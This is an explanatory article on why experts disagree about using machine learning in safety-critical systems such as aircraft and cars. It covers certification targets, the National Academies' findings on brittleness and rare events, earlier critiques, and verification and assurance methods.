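# Machine learning in safety-critical operation: why expert reviewers disagree about timing and readiness

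## What safety-critical operation demands, and who judges readiness

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, car brakes and radiation therapy machines. Engineers have traditionally built such systems from parts whose behaviour someone specified in advance. A machine learning program instead gets its behaviour from training on data. Developers now propose learned components for many of these systems, for example to spot pedestrians in camera images or find a runway in poor visibility. Regulators, standards committees and scientific academies have to judge these proposals, and they disagree about whether the technology is ready and when it could be.

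Existing systems set a high safety standard. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by a US expert committee, the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

### The working vocabulary

Harm, in this field, means physical injury or damage to property or the environment, such as a burn from a radiation machine. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how bad it is, so a reactor meltdown can be a large risk even though it is very rare, and car crashes can be a large risk because they are common. No system has zero risk, so engineers try to get below the tolerable risk, the level society accepts for a given use. The National Academies committee points out that the same aircraft has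 one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military service.

An integrity level is a grade that sets how reliable a safety function must be and how strictly that reliability must be proved. Many industries use four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The committee gives the examples of traffic lights, which could need SIL 1, and the electronic flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft, which would need SIL 4. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists a probability of failure per hour between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for SIL 1, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ for SIL 4.

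A higher integrity level demands more disciplined development as well as a lower failure rate. In the 1970s designers mostly worried about hardware that degrades at random. Complex systems brought systematic failures, which come from a wrong specification, a forgotten requirement or a software error, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives these as the reason integrity levels exist. A software error is unaffected by wear and causes the same failure in every copy when the right conditions arise.

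A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a reactor's emergency shutdown system would link each hazard to the safeguard against it, and each safeguard to its test results. A safety case is valid only within the operating domain it was written for, which is the range of conditions in which the system has to work, such as dry motorways in daylight for a self-driving car.

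### The usual route to approval

Safety engineers often draw the route to approval as a V, with analysis and design down the left arm and testing and approval up the right. Civil aviation has documented its version in detail.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advises applicants to start by examining each function of the aircraft and its systems and asking what would happen if that function stopped or malfunctioned. Each bad outcome, or "failure condition", gets one of five severity grades. The grade determines how rare the condition must be and how rigorously the developers must work. For software, this means meeting a level from A to E under DO-178C, the main aviation software standard.

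| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew too overloaded to rely on | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
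| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The applicant then writes requirements, statements of what the system shall do, and breaks them into finer ones until a programmer can turn each into code. The design must also be fail-safe, which means designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that no such failure is catastrophic. Aircraft therefore carry backup systems and keep them apart from the systems they back up.

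*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes how developers verify software requirement by requirement under DO-178C. They keep links in both directions between requirements, code and tests, and confirm that every requirement has a test. Then they look for code that none of those tests reached, because it suggests either a gap in the requirements or tests, or a program that does something nobody asked for.

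This record-keeping is needed because complex software, unlike a simple system, cannot be tested exhaustively. The FAA notes that nobody can determine all the states such software might enter or run the number of tests required. Disciplined development therefore takes the place of exhaustive testing. At the end, the applicant submits the analysis, and FAA engineers decide whether it shows compliance with the rule. The agency recommends agreeing on the method early so that applicants do not spend years producing the wrong evidence.

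### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure in the top row of the table, one in a billion per flight hour, has a surprisingly rough origin. The FAA traces it to the British Civil Aviation Authority and the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that 10 percent of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a budget of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared budget proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

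10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Neither the 10 percent nor the hundred was a precise measurement. The FAA has kept both values because aircraft certified under them, in combination with fail-safe design, have proved acceptably safe in service. The International Federation of Airworthiness, a professional body, uses the same arithmetic to explain Europe's plan to extend the target to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

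The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition, averaged over all the hours that all aircraft of a type will fly. A condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.1 times, on average, in a fleet that flew 100 million hours. The limit is not a target for the accident rate. Meeting it on paper is not enough if one broken part can bring down the aircraft, or if experience shows that the failure does happen. In other industries, the same figure can limit what an applicant may claim. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), for example, accepts no claim below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for high-integrity control systems in continuous use.

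The failure limit of one in a billion per hour does not apply to every part of an aircraft. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examines a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Its hazard analysis assigns the network level C, with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. That target is far easier to meet, and it uses a different unit. An image classifier's error rate is measured in mistakes per picture, so comparing it with one in a billion per hour requires working out how often a mistake leads to a catastrophe.

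### How a learned component differs

Engineers canntrace the requirements for a learned component through to its code. Its specification, as the National Academies committee puts it, "is a set of training examples". Developers can write a requirement for the whole component, such as "detect a stop sign at 15 metres in rain", but there are no written requirements below that level. A training algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples, and no engineer can point to the weights that implement the "in rain" condition.

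Dmitriev and colleagues identify two problems with applying DO-178C to neural networks. Traceability fails because people cannot map weights to functions. Test coverage also becomes uninformative, because a network's code is a short, repetitive run of arithmetic. They cite a case in which one randomly chosen input exercised all of it. Full coverage is therefore no evidence about unintended behaviour, which comes from the weights. However, the rules that a network cannot satisfy concern fine-grained requirements, which DO-178C does not impose at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore argue that a low-criticality network can meet the existing standard if its weights are frozen before use.

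Engineers disagree about whether the problem is randomness. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European standards group on aviation AI, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, reject that description. They point out that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs. Their argument is the stronger one for frozen networks, where the difficulty lies with inputs unlike the training data. Identifying those inputs is also hard, the National Academies committee explains, because every image is far from every other when they are compared pixel by pixel. This is one of the reasons the committee found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

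### Who the reviewers are

"Expert reviewer" covers people with different jobs. A certification engineer at a regulator must judge whether the evidence for one applicant's design shows compliance with the rule. Analytical tools supplement that judgement but do not replace it, a principle the FAA stated in its original 1982 guidance and has kept in the current version.

Advisory committees recommend what the rules should be. At the FAA, working groups of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee draft these recommendations. One group proposed changes to the system safety rules in 2010, and the FAA published the resulting rule and guidance in August 2024, a long delay given how quickly machine learning changes.

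The National Academies convened a panel to consider metrics, testing, and new ways to assess and reduce risk, and to set a research agenda. Like any academy panel, it does not review or approve applications. A panel with this task will naturally focus on what nobody knows how to do yet.

Standards groups write the methods that applicants later follow. In aviation, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International does this work, drawing on industry, authorities and universities. Its work to establish how and why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI produced SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The committee's first full standard for machine learning, ED-324, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

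Professional bodies and other outsiders mostly take part at the comment stage. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), for example, invited both members and non-members to review the draft and return a comment form. Commenters are responsible for the wording of a document but do not have to sign off on an aircraft.

### "Is it ready?" as several questions

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, a research case study, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a camera system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. Whether the system is ready depends on how someone wants to use it.

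How much proof the sign reader needs depends mostly on its role, and can vary greatly even if the network stays the same. If it shows signs on a display to pilots who are still looking out of the window, a failure is minor and level D suffices. If it raises an alarm or applies the brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance, it needs level C. If it helps keep an aircraft that taxis itself off an occupied runway, it needs level B or A.

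The data requirements also specify three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four kinds of weather, and distances of 10 to 16 metres. They list dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk, but not night. The camera sits between 1.0 and 1.9 metres above the ground, which suits a light aircraft better than an airliner's flight deck. All the images came from flight simulators. One of the networks reached an average precision of 100 percent on its test set, but that result covers only simulated signs under these conditions.

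The fallback is a second network with a different architecture, built by a different person in another programming language and trained on images from another simulator. A monitor compares the two outputs and marks the output as invalid if the networks name different signs or if the boxes they draw around the sign overlap too little. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the cut-off is 0.32. Dmitriev and colleagues chose that value to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time, so one can infer little from it about how many shared mistakes get through. A certification engineer would ask about shared mistakes, since the FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The system's role also matters, because a pilot can read the sign when the display goes blank, but an aircraft taxiing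 by itself needs some other plan.

Finally, on the standard, Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 objectives that apply at level C on top of those for level D. By their own count, which no regulator has endorsed, they met 14 directly and covered 4 more by testing the network model in place of the finished code. For the remaining 5, which include traceability and test coverage, they relied on the two-network design. They also treat each network as a level D part inside a level C system. A reviewer in Europe might object to this because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not lower the level merely because a learned part belongs to a larger system. EASA's rules are still changing, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports a move toward domain-specific requirements. The self-taxiing role has no agreed standard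 yet, because the first issue of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D.

Reviewers fall into three broad camps. Some think learned systems are unfit for safety-critical roles because nobody can supply the proof those roles require. Others think they could become fit, but want the work on reliability and trustworthiness done before anyone's safety depends on them. The rest would start now with limited uses, under stated conditions and with safeguards such as a runtime monitor, a conventional backup or a pilot who can take over.

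## The view that learned systems are not ready

Reviewers who hold this view place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a component whose failure could kill. That person must show that the component will behave acceptably throughout its operating domain, including when something unusual happens. These reviewers think nobody can yet show this for a learned component, and a few think nobody ever will. The National Academies committee makes the fullest technical case for this view, though its members draw a milder conclusion from it than some of their readers do.

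### The National Academies report

George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee, which published its report in October 2025. Eight of the ten members who finished the study worked at universities, one at IBM and one at Microsoft. An eleventh member resigned in July 2024. No regulator, carmaker or aircraft manufacturer was represented on the committee, though it heard from automation experts and safety professionals. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on the risks of advanced AI, paid for the study. Outside experts reviewed the draft, but the National Academies did not ask them to endorse its conclusions.

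The committee considered only physical harm from systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. It excluded chatbots, cybersecurity and the role of the human operator. The last exclusion is a large gap, because many proposals rely on a pilot or driver to catch the machine's mistakes. The committee's evidence stops at the end of 2024.

Within that scope, the committee found that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards" because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and because nobody can guarantee that they will perform consistently in all operating conditions. The committee wants engineers to redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy across the whole operating domain.

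This finding concerns current components. The same committee called machine learning indispensable to the car industry and wrote that it matches or beats people at many tasks. The committee did not ask for a ban, although it noted that some safety standards already forbid certain uses.

Analysts at the New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, were more critical. They wrote in a policy paper that even the most capable models cannot be trusted to work without human supervision where a failure would cause harm. They argue that large language models keep scoring higher on benchmarks without becoming correspondingly more reliable in the real world. But they cite the Academies' report in support, so their paper adds little independent evidence about cars or aircraft.

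### Ninety-seven percent against one in a billion

The committee's best-known argument compares the accuracy of image classifiers with the accuracy that safety-critical systems need. The best image classifier gets 97.0 percent of its answers right on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph. A safety-critical system commonly has to keep its error rate to 10⁻⁹, or be right 99.9999999 percent of the time. The committee concluded that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close that gap. Frueh (2025) quotes Pappas making the same comparison in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*.

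The comparison needs several corrections. The 97.0 percent figure comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), so it was six years old when the committee called it today's best. The classifier was also credited whenever the right label was among its top five guesses. When only the top guess counts, the same network scores 84.3 percent.

The per-image score also has to be converted into errors per hour. A classifier that handles ten images a second gets through 36,000 an hour, so even the generous 3 percent error rate gives:

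36,000 × 0.03 = 1,080 wrong labels per hour

On the single-guess score, there would be about 5,650 errors. Most would do no harm, because a car that labels a van as a lorry still brakes. Many would also be correlated, since a network that mislabels a badly lit sign in one frame will probably mislabel it in the next. Fifty wrong labels over five seconds may therefore amount to one event. This correlation reduces the number of separate events but makes each one more dangerous, because averaging over a few frames will not remove it.

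If all the errors came in runs of fifty, the 1,080 wrong labels would amount to about 22 events an hour. Staying within one catastrophe per billion hours would then require that no more than one event in about 22 billion end in catastrophe. No likely improvement in the classifier's score would reduce the rate of events by a factor that large. The corrected comparison therefore still supports the narrower claim that, for the most dangerous roles, nearly all of the safety has to come from something other than the classifier's accuracy.

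It is much weaker evidence about other roles. The runway-finding network described earlier has a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches, and its task has little in common with sorting photographs from the web. The committee itself told safety engineers to design systems that reach the target even though their learned parts cannot.

### What engineers cannot know about a network

The committee's other arguments would still apply even if the accuracy score rose to 99.99 percent, because they concern what anyone can establish about a network before using it.

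One difficulty with using training examples as the specification is that they can never be complete, since nobody can collect every camera image in combination with every reading from a lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. Engineers therefore have to assume a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples gets an answer between their answers. The National Academies committee notes that some learning algorithms have trouble with this.

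Mathematical proof does not solve this problem. To prove that a program meets a requirement, someone must first write the requirement precisely, and nobody knows how to do that for "there is a car in this image". Researchers can prove narrower things, such as that changing the pixels by less than a certain amount will not alter the label. According to the committee, even those proofs do not scale to large networks, so developers have to fall back on testing.

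Learned systems can struggle with rare events because the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, and it can often do that best by improving on common scenes at the expense of unusual ones. If one image in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry, a network that gets every such image wrong loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, told Frueh that machine learning researchers have mostly looked at average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially near pedestrians and workers. Favouring common cases also leads to errors when cases that were rare in training become common in use. For example, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital that treats mostly military veterans.

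A network can also be right for the wrong reason. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background to identify bears. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection would not have exposed the problem, because those bears would also be standing in snow. Engineers can test for this by swapping the backgrounds and seeing whether the answer changes, but only if they already suspect that the background matters.

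Learned systems can also perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data. The National Academies committee describes a network that learned to fly a racing drone by trial and error and beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track a little, human champions easily outflew it. Similarly, medical models trained on scans from one make of MRI machine lose accuracy on scans from another.

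A novelty detector, the obvious remedy for unfamiliar inputs, is usually a learned component itself. It compares a new object with known ones using features the network learned in training, so it will miss an object that differs in some way the training data never varied. Engineers can hold back a few kinds of object from training and count how many the detector catches. To rely on that count, they must assume that future surprises will resemble the ones they held back, and the committee found that nobody can check this before deployment. This is probably the hardest of the grounds to answer, because it undermines some of the safeguards as well as the component.

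A learned system can fail on an input that looks ordinary to a person. Researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign and made a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. RobustBench is a benchmark that measures how well image classifiers withstand small, deliberate changes to their input. The committee reported that the best accuracy on it had not risen much above 70 percent.

Finally, engineers struggle to trace a network's errors to their causes. When conventional software fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and check what else depended on it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators concluded that the car's vision system had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. Engineers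 can see what went wrong from a log of such labels, but they are still researching how to trace the error to the training data and how to show that retraining has fixed it without creating another.

### Earlier warnings, from 2017 to 2021

Most of these worries are older than the Academies' report. Several came up in a running argument in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists.

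David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, set out the strictest position in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, 2017), writing that "we cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." Parnas classed machine learning with "heuristic" programming, which is built on rules of thumb that usually work. Parnas argued that people can use rules of thumb safely because most people stop when following a rule would be stupid, whereas a computer carries on. A computer should therefore run only programs that can be shown to behave correctly in any situation that might arise, in Parnas's view.

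In *Learning Machine Learning*, a December 2018 column in Communications of the ACM, Ted Lewis and Peter Denning asked how anyone could know that a network used for medical diagnosis or weapons control would not cause a disaster, and answered, "The answer is we cannot." They explained that a network is quite reliable on inputs from its training set, but that there were many examples of poor responses to new inputs. They called this the fragility problem.

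Parnas answered two months later in a letter printed in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Lines in the China Region Special Section*. He wrote that machine learning is often "a lazy programmer's way to solve a problem" and that conventional software could do anything a neural network does. Lewis and Denning mostly agreed. They added that special-purpose hardware made networks hard to beat on performance, and that people have a powerful motive to get a solution quickly, even one nobody understands.

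Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun, researchers in Wollongong, Australia, thought that all three had understated the problem. Their August 2019 letter in Communications of the ACM, *A Case Against Mission-Critical Applications of Machine Learning*, describes tests on the lidar obstacle detector in Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Zhou and Sun added ten random points to frames from Apollo's own training data, each of which normally contained more than 100,000 points. The added points were outside the area where the car would drive, so they should have made no difference. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the detector missed an obstacle on the road that it had found without them.

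The researchers then removed added points to find the fewest that still caused each failure. A single point was enough in 24 of the 27 failures, and the other three took two. One point could represent a speck in the air or ordinary sensor noise. This is more troubling than failure on strange inputs, because these frames were almost identical to ones the network had trained on.

If each point acts independently, a random point had roughly a one in 400 chance of hiding an obstacle, not 2.4 percent. Zhou and Sun added 10,000 points in all, and they found the single points by trimming cases that had already failed. They also tested only a detector, and a whole car may have other sensors and several frames in which to recover. Still, one in 400 is very high for something as common as dust.

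Some of these arguments have held up better than others. Parnas was right that a programmer could in principle reproduce a trained network in ordinary code, since a network is only arithmetic. But the suggestion that conventional methods would work as well has proved wrong for vision. According to the National Academies committee, deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet from 26 percent with traditional methods to under 3 percent. Zhou and Sun's figures describe one product in 2019 and don't show how current vehicles perform. Researchers have since built better tools for explaining networks and for training them to resist small disturbances, but the committee reviewed this work and still considered both problems unsolved.

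The fragility problem is also called brittleness. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) defines it as an algorithm's failure to generalise or adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions. Cummings, an engineer, argues that the problem arises because machine learning does only what psychologists call bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensory input. People also use top-down reasoning, filling the gaps from experience and expectation. This lets a driver recognise a stop sign partly hidden by a branch.

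On this account, a learned system should keep a car between clear lane markings well but handle contradictory road signs badly, because the signs involve far more uncertainty. Engineers usually respond to a failure by collecting more examples of it. Cummings doubted that this could go on indefinitely, since every new sensor and every new condition needs its own data. Cummings also did not accept demonstrations as a substitute for testing, because companies had given the impressive ones in sunshine on well-marked roads.

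One of the article's examples is weaker than it looks. A driverless shuttle and a slowly reversing lorry collided after the lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up too. Cummings blamed the shuttle's inability to understand the driver's intentions, but the shuttle could not drive in reverse at all, so better reasoning alone would not have solved the problem.

Models trained on images and text together can now describe a scene, recognise a half-hidden sign and draw on background knowledge about what is likely to happen next, so the claim that machine learning lacks top-down reasoning is out of date. The objection about reliability still holds. Even if a model nearly always infers the hidden sign, a certification engineer still has no upper limit on how often it will fail. The committee judged in 2025 that models of this kind still fell short of safety standards.

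### The pilots' objection

Pilots have raised a different concern, about who is in charge. In a joint paper of December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) describe "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can understand or trace, as unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. They think regulators should certify AI to the same standard as any other aviation system and never scrutinize a system less because it is labeled "AI".

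They would also limit what even a transparent system may do. It should always offer the pilot more than one option and show how it chose them and how confident it is in each. The pilot chooses one or none and starts any action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that acts on the system's output. These limits are proposed partly because, when a machine contributes to a decision, the pilot may no longer know who is legally liable, and may start choosing the option that shifts the blame instead of the safest one.

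The two organisations oppose campaigns to build trust in AI for its own sake. They want "calibrated" trust, in which pilots rely on a system only as much as its actual abilities justify. Pilots who rely on it too much could become less perceptive just when they need to catch a mistake.

These organisations represent people whose jobs and authority are at stake, and the paper opens with a demand that pilots control the use of their flight data and be compensated for it. That is a reason to check the argument, but not to dismiss it. A more serious problem is that the demand to apply the same standard to everything conflicts with the demand to ban every black box. Dmitriev and colleagues argued that a frozen network could already meet the existing software standard at level D. A regulator who applied the same standard to everything could therefore approve a network that only displays runway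 signs, while a ban on every black box would rule that network out.

### Two replies

Supporters of learned systems often point out that people are opaque too. Lewis and Denning themselves wrote that reading a network's weights is as hopeless as looking for someone's motives in the connections of the brain. Yet regulators license pilots and drivers without understanding their brains, relying instead on exams, medical checks and supervised practice.

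This reply counters the strict form of Parnas's rule, because society does trust some things that nobody can inspect, but it gives less reason to trust any particular network. Examiners can pass a pilot after a few dozen hours of observation because they know a great deal about how people behave between the situations they test. They know that people get tired and distracted, and cockpits and duty hours are designed to allow for that. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a detector that fails to detect an obstacle because of one stray point. A flaw in a network is also present in every vehicle that carries a copy, whereas two drivers rarely have exactly the same weakness.

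The other reply is that a system can be safe even if one of its components is unreliable. The Academies committee recommends designing around learned parts, following the fail-safe approach that aircraft engineers already use. The committee and its critics agree on this, but they disagree over whether the safeguards deserve the confidence that designers place in them. The car in the Tempe crash had a human supervisor on board, and Cummings counts the crash among the cases where an inattentive driver failed to realise that the car still needed human judgement. An automatic safeguard can have the same weakness as the part it protects. A car limited to motorways in good weather has to detect fog, and if it does so with a learned vision system, errors in that system can let it drive in fog. The reply is therefore most convincing when the safeguard works by different means from the part it protects.

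### "Not yet" and "not by this method"

People who call learned systems unready disagree about whether that could change. The Academies committee thought they could become ready. It proposed a research agenda and would accept a component whose accuracy engineers had verified across its whole operating domain. Cummings used the stronger word "fundamentally" about the reasoning these systems lack, but still asked companies and regulators to agree on certification tests, which would be pointless for a technology that could never pass. Even Lewis and Denning, who said flatly "we cannot", allowed that experiments might build trust "slowly and deliberately".

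Parnas rejects the method itself. A million more hours of successful testing might persuade the committee about some uses but would not satisfy Parnas, because the developers would still not know what their program does in every circumstance. The pilots' organisations are harder to classify because they object to systems that nobody can trace, so they could accept a learned system that people could follow, at least as a source of options.

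Conventional software often fails Parnas's standard too. Parnas conceded this in his reply to Zhou and Sun, writing that developers should know exactly what their product will do but rarely can, because they build systems that are so complex and badly structured. The Boeing 737 MAX, which Cummings cites as a case of immature software in a mature aircraft, was running conventional code. If reviewers applied the standard consistently, they would have to reject much conventional software as well as neural networks.

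In his 2017 column, Parnas makes one exception, for programs that use rules of thumb only to choose among acceptable solutions or rank them. Under that exception, a learned component could rank emergency landing sites for an aircraft if a conventional program had already checked that every site was safe.

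## The view that reliability work must come first

Many reviewers who accept that learned components fall short today expect engineers to close the gap, and want that work done before anyone's life depends on the result. They argue that a regulator can approve a safety-critical system only on evidence, and that the evidence must be stronger when a failure could do more harm. Engineers cannot yet produce strong enough evidence for a learned component because their methods for specifying, testing and verifying one are immature, and better methods will take years of research. In these reviewers' view, anyone who deploys the component in the meantime exposes people to a risk that nobody has measured.

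The argument is much stronger for some roles than for others. A frozen network that only shows runway signs to a pilot may already be able to meet the existing software standard, as Dmitriev and colleagues argued, in which case its developers need no new science. The argument also depends on how one judges an unmeasured risk, which may turn out to be small. People who put the groundwork first think the risk should be measured before passengers and pedestrians are exposed to it.

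The National Academies committee holds a moderate version of this view. It wants regulators to rely less on investigating accidents, and manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use. It also wants experts to review deployment plans in advance, much as institutional review boards review experiments on people. Before that point, the committee sees a place for limited trials in regulatory sandboxes, where developers test a system under supervision while the authorities work out the rules.

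### The research agenda

The committee listed ten research gaps. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop, covers much of the same ground. Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist, organised the workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. The two documents are not fully independent. Pappas, who chaired the Academies committee, took part in the workshop, and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the Academies study, was a partner in the NSF research programme whose investigators met there.

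Much of the work concerns data. Machine learning researchers usually take a data set as given and try to get the best score on it. Safety engineers would first write down what the data must contain, such as pedestrians at every hour of the day, and then collect it. The National Academies committee wants tools that show engineers how a data set varies and where it hardly varies. It also wants public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm could result in each. Few such data sets exist for safety-critical work.

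Scenarios matter because a network's failure rate depends on where people use it. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails once in a million encounters on clear days and once in a thousand in snow. If snow accounts for 1 percent of encounters, the detector fails about 11 times per million. If snow accounts for 20 percent, it fails about 201 times per million. The committee wants training methods that keep the risk below a set limit across a whole range of such mixtures, which is a form of robustness. A single network that handles every mixture may be so cautious that it performs badly, so the committee suggests combining several models or switching between them. Workshop participants were similarly concerned that designers who exaggerate the worst case could make a system less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow is more likely to be hit from behind.

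Engineers also want to know how far to trust each output. A network usually gives each answer a score that looks like a probability. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the network is right, so that nine in ten of the objects it labels "pedestrian" with 90 percent confidence are pedestrians. A car could then slow down when confidence drops. Engineers can often correct badly calibrated scores with a formula that has one or two adjustable numbers. For some tasks they can keep adjusting those numbers during use, because a few seconds after a car predicts where a cyclist will go, its sensors record where the cyclist went.

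Conformal prediction, another method, gives a set of possible labels instead of one. Engineers run the network on labelled pictures that it did not train on, and choose a cut-off that keeps the right label in the set 99 percent of the time. An easy photograph of a fox squirrel gets a single label, while a confusing one gets several. The 99 percent guarantee holds only while new pictures resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, and it still allows one miss in a hundred. The committee found no general method for complicated predictions, such as the future paths of all the vehicles, cyclists and skateboarders around a car.

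Confidence scores mean little for an object the network has never learned to recognise, such as a new kind of scooter, and novelty detectors have the blind spots described earlier. The committee raised but did not answer the questions of whether training on huge collections of unrelated images, or on artificial images with extra variety, would reduce the problem, and whether anyone could estimate how many kinds of object a data set lacks.

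Explanation methods help engineers catch networks that reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Some highlight the parts of an image that led to the answer, and for the bear classifier described earlier they should highlight the snow. Others pick out the training examples that most influenced the answer. The committee compares both kinds to a programmer's debugging tools, which also take a lot of labour. Someone has to look at the highlighted snow and realise it is the problem, which nobody can do for millions of images.

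The remaining gaps concern testing. Researchers mostly test a model by itself, but a certification engineer has to judge the whole system that contains it. The committee says that machine learning researchers have concentrated on performance in expected conditions, have recently begun to study slightly altered ones, and have largely ignored recovery from events that nobody predicted. It calls the methods for evaluating complete systems with learned parts "largely a green field".

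### What it takes to prove something about a network

Formal verification, which aims to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a given range, would give stronger evidence than testing. Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition, so progress is easier to follow than in other reliability work.

A toy network shows how such a proof works. Its one input, x, ranges from 0 to 1. One unit computes x − 0.5, another computes 0.5 − x, and each replaces a negative result with zero, as the units in many vision networks do. The output is the sum of the two results, and it must never exceed 0.6.

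A quick method bounds each unit separately. Neither can exceed 0.5, so their sum cannot exceed 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it does not account for the two units never reaching 0.5 together. The verification program therefore splits the problem into two cases. When x is 0.5 or more, the unit that computes 0.5 − x gives zero, and the output is at most 0.5. When x is 0.5 or less, the unit that computes x − 0.5 gives zero, and the output is again at most 0.5. These cases cover every possible input, so the requirement holds.

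This method, called branch and bound, soon requires a lot of computation. Each unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. Researchers look for tighter bounds that are still quick to compute, which leave fewer units to split.

Verification has worked best on small networks with simple inputs. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is a common test case. Each of its networks has 300 hidden units and takes a handful of numbers as input, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) describe one ACAS Xu proof in which engineers used verification software to check that a network's alerts were consistent across each region of inputs.

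Networks that process camera images are much harder to verify. The National Academies committee reported that researchers had benchmarked the leading approach on small data sets, such as CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, while a high-definition video frame has about two million. Precise methods struggled even with small versions of ResNet, a widely used vision network. The committee judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models and saw no feasible way to scale existing methods to provide useful guarantees for large general-purpose models. Participants in the 2025 workshop also reported serious difficulties with scale.

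A faster verifier would not solve the whole problem, because guarantees against small pixel changes are of limited use. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, users who know that a network tolerates pixel changes of 0.06 for one picture still know little about how it handles rain. Some researchers now train a generative model to imitate changes such as bad weather, then verify the network against the variations that the model can produce. The resulting proof applies to real rain only to the extent that the imitation resembles it.

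For now, proof is most useful for small controllers with a few meaningful inputs. A safety case for a camera system has to rely mainly on other evidence.

### An assurance process, stage by stage

Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to organise that evidence into a safety case. It has six stages, and developers go back to earlier ones when they find problems. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars and counts 34 pieces of documentation that the process produces. The York team illustrates the stages with examples, including a detector that looks for pedestrians as a car approaches a crossing.

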